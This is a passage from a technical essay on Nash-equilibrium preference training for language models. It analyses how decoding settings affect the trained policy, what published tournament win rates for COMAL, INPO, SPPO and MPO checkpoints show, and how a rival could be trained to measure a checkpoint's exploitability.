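| B, C, A | 35% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| C, A, B | 25% | 30% | 50% | 20% |

The second-largest group has the worst chances. It gets its last choice half the time, while the smallest group gets its last choice a fifth of the time.

A developer might want each response to appear as often as the population's preferences warrant, which Shi and colleagues call preference matching. They prove that no smooth and learnable payoff Ψ can guarantee a unique equilibrium equal to such a target policy, even if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The equilibrium also depends on the choice of payoff. In the three-response game, using win probabilities as the payoff gives the responses shares of 36%, 27% and 36%. Using log-odds gives 38%, 24% and 38%, and a payoff based only on which response has the majority gives a third each. All these policies stay within the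 Smith set, and fairness alone does not seem to be a reason to choose one over the others.

The case for randomizing is strongest when the groups are equal in size and their preferences form a symmetric cycle. Each person then has the same chance of getting their first, second or last choice, whereas a fixed answer would always give one group its favorite and another its last choice. Each draw still pleases one third of the population and disappoints another third, but who is disappointed varies from draw to draw, which spreads the disappointment over time for people who ask many such questions. Someone who asks once gets a fair chance but may still see the answer they like least.

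In the symmetric case, a user's chance of finding their favorite rises from 33% after one response to 56% after two and 70% after three. Pásztor and colleagues compare this with their Follower, which always replies with the response that beats the previous one. It reaches the user's favorite 67% of the time after two responses and always after three. Sampling from the Nash policy while excluding earlier answers would do equally well here, so the Follower's advantage comes from not repeating a response.

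Pásztor and colleagues also object that random answers may be undesirable where users need consistency. This seems right for medical or legal questions, where random answers could give two people with the same problem different advice. For a question that divides the public, a single response that sets out the main positions may be better than one position drawn at random. Such a response is also an option in the game and could be the Condorcet winner.

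### Temperature and top-p

The server's decoding settings, most commonly temperature, can change the distribution from which the user's response is sampled. Applied to whole responses, a temperature of θ raises each probability to the power 1/θ and renormalizes. In the three-response game, a temperature of 0.5 squares the Nash probabilities, which puts them in the ratio 16:9:16. Response b falls from 27% to 22%, and the worst-case win rate falls from 50% to 47.1%.

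Real systems apply temperature to each next token, which can give a different result. Suppose b and c begin with the same token. That token has a probability of 7/11, so a temperature of 0.5 strongly favors it over a's first token. If a and b share their first token instead, the same temperature favors a and b. The responses and preferences are identical in both cases, but the worst-case win rate is 46.4% in the first and 40.5% in the second.

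Paraphrases cause a similar problem. If the Nash policy divides c's probability equally between two wordings, squaring the probabilities of whole responses gives c less total probability than it would get with a single wording, and the worst-case win rate falls to 40.3%. Temperature sampling therefore does not preserve the Nash policy's clone consistency.

Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches p, drops the rest and renormalizes. If a, b and c begin with different tokens, p = 0.9 changes nothing, because a and c together have a probability of only 72.7%, so b stays. At p = 0.7, it drops b, and the worst-case win rate falls to 35%.

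| Way of serving the Nash policy | Probabilities of a, b, c | Worst-case win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling without changes | 36.4%, 27.3%, 36.4% | 50.0% |
| Temperature 0.5, whole responses | 39.0%, 22.0%, 39.0% | 47.1% |
| Temperature 0.5 per token, b and c share the first token | 24.6%, 27.1%, 48.2% | 46.4% |
| Temperature 0.5 per token, a and b share the first token | 48.2%, 27.1%, 24.6% | 40.5% |
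| Temperature 0.5, whole responses, c has two wordings | 48.5%, 27.3%, 24.2% | 40.3% |
| Top-p with p = 0.7, different first tokens | 50%, 0%, 50% | 35.0% |
| Always the most probable response | 100% a or 100% c | 10% or 20% |

The probability that top-p removes at each token compounds over a long response. If it removed exactly 5% at each of 200 tokens, the remaining responses would have a total probability of only 0.0035% under the original model. The served policy might still have a similar win rate to the original, since many of the removed responses differ only in wording from those that remain, but the theorem no longer covers it.

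The guarantees from the Smith set and Pareto efficiency are more robust for an exact Nash policy, because temperature sampling, top-p and greedy decoding never produce a response to which the model gave zero probability. For an approximate policy, these decoding methods can make a bad response more likely. Suppose one response outside the Smith set has a probability of 10%, and the other 90% is spread evenly over 100 wordings of a good answer. Greedy decoding would then always produce the bad response.

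Low temperatures can also help when a prompt has a Condorcet winner that is already the most probable response, because always giving that response is the Nash policy. In the earlier Bradley-Terry game, the regularized equilibrium gives c about 97% of the time, so always choosing c removes the remaining 1.4 points of exploitability. Low temperatures do harm only on prompts with cycles among the top responses, which may be a small share of real prompts.

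A developer who knows the decoding settings in advance can also include them in the game. To serve the Nash policy at a temperature of 0.5, the underlying model should assign probabilities to a, b and c in proportion to the square roots of 4, 3 and 4, or about 35%, 30% and 35%. This works for any positive temperature but not for greedy decoding, which removes all randomness.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and returns the one that a scorer ranks highest. Using a reward model as the scorer brings back the fixed ranking that Nash methods were meant to avoid. If the scorer ranks the responses in the three-response game by total wins (c, then b, then a), best-of-four sampling from the Nash policy returns c 83.6% of the time, which lowers the worst-case win rate to 30.8%. As n grows, the worst-case win rate approaches 20%.

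A pairwise judge behaves differently. Suppose the server draws two responses from π and returns the one that wins a single comparison under P. The probability of returning y is

2 × π(y) × P(y beats π).

If π is an exact Nash policy, every response y it can give has P(y beats π) = 1/2, so the formula reduces to π(y). Best-of-2 with the training judge therefore leaves π unchanged.

Developers can therefore test whether a policy is exploitable by comparing it with its own best-of-2 version. For any policy π, the best-of-2 version wins with probability 1/2 + 2V, where V is the variance of P(y beats π) over responses y drawn from π, so a win rate clearly above 50% shows that the policy is exploitable. But a policy can be exploitable even when the win rate is close to 50%. For the starting policy of the earlier 35-round run, best-of-2 wins only 51.8% of the time, although the policy's exploitability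 is 14 points. The test also can't detect strong responses that the policy never gives.

### Whether trained models keep the intended spread

Even with plain sampling at a temperature of 1, the trained model's probabilities may differ from those the theory requires. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xiao and others on "preference collapse" in RLHF, where a model trained without suitable regularization can give the highest-reward response more often than the preferences warrant, even when the reward model represents those preferences accurately. If the reference model already gives only one response, a KL penalty of any strength cannot restore the others.

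Nash training with a KL penalty has the same limitation. Two responses with equal win rates against the regularized equilibrium policy keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model. If earlier fine-tuning made one of them a hundred times as likely as the other, it stays a hundred times as likely at equilibrium.

Small errors in the judge can also remove variety. If people like two responses equally and the reference model gives them equally often, but the judge slightly favors the first, at 51%, then the log-odds of the first response in the regularized equilibrium are 0.01/τ. The first response appears 78% of the time with τ = 0.008, and 99.7% of the time with INPO's τ of about 0.0017. In this case, a weakly penalized Nash policy is nearly as sensitive as reward models, which Swamy and colleagues criticize because a tiny error in the scores can leave half the population unsatisfied.

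Training data can add a further mismatch. In the COMAL experiments, Liu and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.8 and trained on the best and worst. The theoretical update compares responses with draws from the current policy, which corresponds to a temperature of 1.

A tournament between models might not reveal a loss of variety. In the three-response game, "always b" ties with the Nash policy, although the Nash policy randomizes among all three responses. The response probabilities are more informative. A developer counting how often b appears would need about 530 responses to the same prompt to distinguish the Nash policy from its version at a temperature of 0.5 (for 80% power at the 5% level). With free text, the developer would also have to decide which wordings count as the same answer. Reading the probabilities of a short list of known responses directly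 from the model avoids sampling error but misses any paraphrases that aren't on the list.

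## What do published win rates show about the released checkpoints?

The 50% guarantee applies even against the best possible rival, but a published tournament includes only a few models. A checkpoint's lowest win rate in the table is therefore an upper limit on its worst-case win rate, so the table can show that the checkpoint falls short of the guarantee but not that it meets it.

A checkpoint's exploitability is the gap between 50% and its worst-case win rate. That worst case is at most 50%, because the checkpoint would win half its comparisons with a copy of itself. Only a loss to another model can lower this limit, so beating ten models leaves it unchanged. If the checkpoint wins 45% of comparisons with some rival, its exploitability is at least 5 points.

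In the three-response game, the last policy of the 35-round run, π₃₅, would do well in a small tournament against π₂₀ and π₃₀, winning 57% of the time against each. But a policy that always answers c beats it 72.5% of the time.

### Forty-two iterations with a small model

The COMAL paper is unusually informative because it reports results for both the best and the final checkpoints. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, on example conversations and started every method from the resulting model, called SFT (for supervised fine-tuning). They split the 64,000 instructions in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, into six parts. Each iteration used one part, and the longest runs had 42 iterations, or seven passes through the data.

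DPO and IPO each made a single pass, using responses sampled from the SFT model. Iterative IPO, which approximates plain multiplicative weights, sampled new responses in every iteration. INPO-Small ran INPO with a weak penalty, and INPO-Large ran it with one five times as strong. COMAL's first two passes were the same as INPO-Small's. It then made its current checkpoint the new reference policy and switched to the stronger penalty.

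The test instructions came from the AlpacaEval benchmark, and the judge was the same model that had labeled the training data. The table gives the win rate of the model in each row against the model in each column. Liu and colleagues chose the best checkpoints by validation loss. The table compares best checkpoints only with each other, and likewise for final checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | SFT | DPO | IPO | Iterative IPO | INPO-Large | INPO-Small | COMAL |
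|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative IPO, best | 67.3% | 62.4% | 58.8% | 50.0% | 48.2% | 44.7% | 44.1% |
| INPO-Large, best | 77.0% | 69.8% | 67.8% | 51.8% | 50.0% | 46.2% | 44.8% |
| INPO-Small, best | 73.7% | 66.2% | 66.5% | 55.3% | 53.8% | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| COMAL, best | 74.5% | 70.6% | 68.8% | 55.9% | 55.2% | 51.3% | 50.0% |
| Iterative IPO, final | 67.3% | 62.4% | 58.8% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 45.5% |
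| INPO-Large, final | 70.4% | 63.0% | 61.6% | 49.1% | 50.0% | 48.1% | 41.6% |
| INPO-Small, final | 68.6% | 61.1% | 59.9% | 50.9% | 51.9% | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| COMAL, final | 74.5% | 67.8% | 65.1% | 54.5% | 58.4% | 56.8% | 50.0% |

COMAL beats all six other models in both comparisons, so the table doesn't show how exploitable COMAL is. It does give estimates for the models that lose. Under this judge, the DPO model's exploitability is at least about 21 points, and that of INPO-Large's final checkpoint is at least about 8.

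The SFT, DPO and IPO models are the same in both halves of the table, so win rates against them can show whether a model declined. INPO-Large's average win rate against these three falls from 71.6% at its best checkpoint to 65.0% at its final one, INPO-Small's from 68.8% to 63.2%, and COMAL's from 71.3% to 69.2%. Yet the average win rate that Liu and colleagues report for COMAL, over all seven columns, rises from 60.90% to 61.02% because the two INPO models get worse, so a model's tournament average can rise even when the model has declined.

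### What 51.3% supports

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, and the percentages in the COMAL paper match whole numbers of wins out of 805. COMAL's 51.3% win rate against INPO-Small corresponds to 413 wins and 392 losses. With 805 independent comparisons, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 47.9% to 54.8%. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur in nearly half of such tests.

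Liu and colleagues describe COMAL's win rate as "strictly above 50%" against every other checkpoint. This is true of the instructions tested, but the data do not establish that COMAL beats INPO-Small on AlpacaEval-style instructions in general. If the true win rate against INPO-Small were 51.3%, a test would need about 11,500 instructions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from a tie. The interval also does not account for variation between training runs, and a second run with a different random seed could produce a better or worse checkpoint.

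The difference between the final checkpoints is much clearer, with COMAL winning 56.8% against INPO-Small, nearly four standard errors above 50%. COMAL's best checkpoint is about as good as INPO-Small's, but its performance drops less when training continues, so the experiment is stronger evidence of greater stability than of higher peak performance. We can't tell how much of the greater stability comes from moving the reference policy, because the penalty became stronger at the same time.

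Results against weak opponents can mislead. INPO-Large's best checkpoint has win rates 1.4 to 3.6 points higher than INPO-Small's against SFT, DPO and IPO, but it wins only 46.2% of direct comparisons with INPO-Small. A developer who tested only against the three older models would choose INPO-Large. The evidence for this reversal is weak, though, because the direct result is about two standard errors from a tie and each of the other differences is small enough to be noise.

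### Larger models and a judge without cycles

The ICLR 2026 version of the COMAL paper adds experiments that train Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B for 18 iterations each. With Llama, iterative IPO and INPO both deteriorated rapidly from the seventh iteration, just after the first pass through the data. Liu and colleagues therefore scored these two methods at their best checkpoints and COMAL at its final one, which favors those two methods. COMAL still won at least 60.2% of comparisons with every other method in the Llama experiment, and at least 56.9% in the Qwen2.5 experiment.

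The Llama runs also differed in penalty strength. COMAL used a weak penalty for the first pass and one 50 times as strong afterwards, while each of the other runs kept a single setting. The Qwen2.5 experiment better isolates the effect of moving the reference policy because all its methods used the same penalty strength. COMAL beat INPO 57.9% of the time in that experiment.

The Llama results contain a stronger example of the reversal seen with INPO-Large.

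| Model | Win rate against the starting model | COMAL's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative IPO | 94.2% | 60.2% |
| IPO | 93.0% | 78.4% |
| INPO | 92.9% | 64.2% |
| DPO | 92.4% | 78.6% |
| COMAL | 90.4% | 50.0% |

COMAL has the lowest win rate of the five against the starting model but beats the other four directly. The gap between iterative IPO and COMAL in the first column is 30 of 805 instructions, which is unlikely to be chance. COMAL may show this pattern because it gives a poor answer slightly more often but a better answer most of the time. Choosing checkpoints by their win rate against the starting model, as the EGPO experiments did, can therefore pick a model that clearly loses to another candidate.

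These larger experiments are a poor test of whether a method can handle cyclic preferences. The judge averages the probabilities from two Bradley-Terry reward models:

P(y beats y') = ½σ(r₁(y) − r₁(y')) + ½σ(r₂(y) − r₂(y')),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Liu and colleagues chose this mixture to simulate a diverse group of annotators, and they are right that a single Bradley-Terry model can't generally reproduce its probabilities. However, the mixture can't produce a majority cycle. The function σ(z) − ½ is increasing, and changing the sign of z only changes the sign of its value. The average above is therefore greater than ½ exactly when the two score differences have a positive sum. Whichever response has the higher total r₁ + r₂ wins the majority.

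For example, if the first reward model scores y 2 points above y' and the second scores y' 1 point above y, y wins 57.5% of the time. So unless there is a tie for first place, every prompt has a Condorcet winner, the response with the highest total score, and the Nash policy always gives it. Ordinary RLHF on the sum of the two scores would aim for the same response. Cycles in the judge's preferences also can't explain why iterative IPO and INPO deteriorated. Liu and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already had so much training that further updates were delicate.

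The judge in the Qwen2-1.5B experiment compares two responses directly instead of scoring each one separately, so its preferences can form cycles. This makes the smaller experiment more relevant, although its results don't show how often cycles occurred.

### Tests against one opponent

Many published results use only one opponent. In 2024, Wu and colleagues reported that SPPO won 28.5% of comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 when training started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and 38.8% when it started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both figures are statistically corrected for answer length. They were strong results for small open models at the time, and the Mistral result was more than 11 points above the starting model's. GPT-4-Turbo has long been superseded, so the scores are now mainly evidence about the training method.

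They also show that the checkpoints don't have a 50% guarantee under the benchmark's judge, because GPT-4-Turbo beats both of them. This doesn't contradict SPPO's theorem, which concerns the mixture's win rate under the judge used in training. Wu and colleagues used PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, as that judge. But a reader who takes "preferred over any other policy" as a description of the released model would overestimate the Mistral checkpoint's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo by more than 20 points.

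Wang and colleagues used MPO to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on safety-related prompts for three rounds of self-play. They then used GPT-4o to compare the fine-tuned model's answers with those of the starting model.

| MPO checkpoint | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 51.8% | 26.5% | 21.7% |
| Round 2 | 69.9% | 19.3% | 10.8% |
| Round 3 | 79.5% | 10.9% | 9.6% |

If a tie counts as half a win, the third checkpoint scores about 85%. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 83 questions, which would give a margin of error of about 7 points. Even with that margin, the score shows a large improvement over the starting model, but it is not evidence that the policy is approaching an equilibrium. In the 35-round run, π₁₀ had the highest win rate against the starting policy and was still highly exploitable.

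Wang and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B for four rounds. Its average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of tests with right and wrong answers, rose from 33.2 to 34.0. Such scores can show whether preference training has damaged a model's other abilities, but they don't compare the model with a rival or measure exploitability.

Testing against more opponents helps somewhat. In their early summarization experiments, Munos and colleagues compared each of 14 models with the other 13. A model that beats all 13 could still lose to an untested policy, so its worst-case win rate remains unknown.

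### When the judge changes

In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared their method with Nash-MD, using judges that neither model had trained with. Their method looks for a policy that does well under every preference model within a chosen distance of the one supplied. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarize posts from the TL;DR dataset, with PairRM as the training judge, and used three language models to judge summaries of 1,000 posts. The table gives the robust model's win rate against Nash-MD.

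| Distance allowed in training | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Gemma 4 | Nemotron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |

Nash-MD clearly loses five of the six comparisons and roughly ties the other, given a margin of error of about 3 points. Its exploitability under Nemotron 3 is at least about 23 points. As with SPPO, these results don't contradict the original guarantee, because Nash-MD aims for a regularized equilibrium under PairRM. They do show that a good result under the training judge may be weak evidence of how a policy will do under other judges.

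The robust method has no proven guarantee for its language model either. Its convergence theorem covers the average of all iterates in a game with a limited number of responses. Ahmed and colleagues write that their experiments "illustrate the method and verify no guarantee". They also found that PairRM's preferences formed cycles in only 1.4% of the response triples they checked. SPPO also used PairRM as its judge, so cycles may have been rare in its training too.

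In a separate experiment with continuations of film reviews, Ahmed and colleagues report "win rates" as high as 98.6%, but they use the term for the share of sampled preference models under which the robust policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the baseline. A policy that won 50.1% of comparisons under every preference model would score 100%.

COMAL's clear advantage in direct comparisons under the training judge does not carry over to AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 compared answers with those of a fixed opponent. In the Llama experiment, COMAL scored 53.5 on AlpacaEval and iterative IPO 50.6, but iterative IPO led on Arena-Hard by 43.8 to 41.3. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, iterative IPO was slightly ahead on both. Part of the reason may be that comparison with a fixed opponent measures something different, as Liu and colleagues point out for Arena-Hard.

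### Training a rival to win

None of the rivals above was trained to beat a particular finished checkpoint. DPO, INPO and the others were trained on their own objectives, and the Leader and Follower of Pásztor and colleagues, which together beat a Nash-MD checkpoint, were trained against each other. A rival trained against the checkpoint it faces would be a much harder test.

Such a rival is easier to train than a Nash policy because its opponent no longer changes. Let π be the served policy, with its decoding settings fixed. The rival's win rate is the average, over its own responses, of

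r(y) = P(y beats π).

The reward r(y) is a single number for each response, so standard reinforcement learning can maximize it. To estimate r(y), the tester samples several responses from π and averages the judge's probabilities that y beats them. Wang and colleagues warn that training with a general preference model risks overfitting to the opponent, but here the rival should overfit to its opponent, π.

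To save compute, the rival can skip training and instead sample n candidate responses from π, estimate r for each and return the best. Against π₃₅ in the three-response game, with exact win rates, this rival wins 62% of the time with four candidates and 72% with 16, close to the best possible rival's 72.5%. With a language model, this method can only find weaknesses that show up in π's own responses. A rival trained from a different model could find others.

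The final score must come from new responses by π, on prompts that the rival did not train on. Otherwise selection inflates the result. If 16 candidates all tie exactly with π and the tester estimates each one's win rate from 100 verdicts, the best of them will appear to win about 59% of the time. A test with 805 prompts and one verdict on each reliably detects an exploitability of about 5 points. Detecting 1 point takes nearly 20,000 prompts, though fewer may be enough if the judge outputs probabilities instead of single verdicts.

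A rival that wins 60% of comparisons on new prompts would show that the checkpoint's exploitability is at least about 10 points. If the rival doesn't win, the result is harder to interpret, because its training may have failed. The tester could check this by training a rival in the same way against a policy with a known weakness, such as the same checkpoint with greedy decoding on prompts where its usual answer loses to another. Several runs from different starting models would also help.

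The rival might win with text that exploits flaws in the judge, such as empty flattery or odd formatting. Such a win would still count against a guarantee stated in terms of that judge. Testing a claim about human preferences would also require people to compare the responses.

For methods with a KL penalty, the tester should also measure the KL divergence of both the rival and the checkpoint from the reference policy. At the regularized equilibrium, a rival's win rate can exceed 50% by at most τ times the difference between the two divergences, in nats. For INPO-Large in the Qwen2-1.5B experiment, τ was about 0.0033. COMAL's final checkpoint beat INPO-Large's 58.4% of the time, so if INPO-Large had reached its equilibrium, COMAL's checkpoint would have to be at least 25 nats further from the SFT model than INPO-Large's. A smaller difference would suggest that INPO-Large had not converged,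 although sampling error makes the threshold approximate.

To measure what a developer loses by releasing one checkpoint instead of the mixture, the tester would train separate rivals, with the same budget, against the final checkpoint, the selected checkpoint and the mixture. If the final checkpoint's rival wins 60% of comparisons and the mixture's rival wins 52%, then releasing the final checkpoint lowers the worst-case win rate by about 8 points, judging by these rivals alone.

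This experiment is feasible with a small model. All 42 checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model take about 126 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. In the COMAL experiments, one iteration took about five hours on eight GPUs, so training a rival for six iterations would take about 30 hours, compared with 210 for the original run. Liu and colleagues have published their code and trained models, so other researchers could run at least the part of the test that needs only a finished checkpoint.
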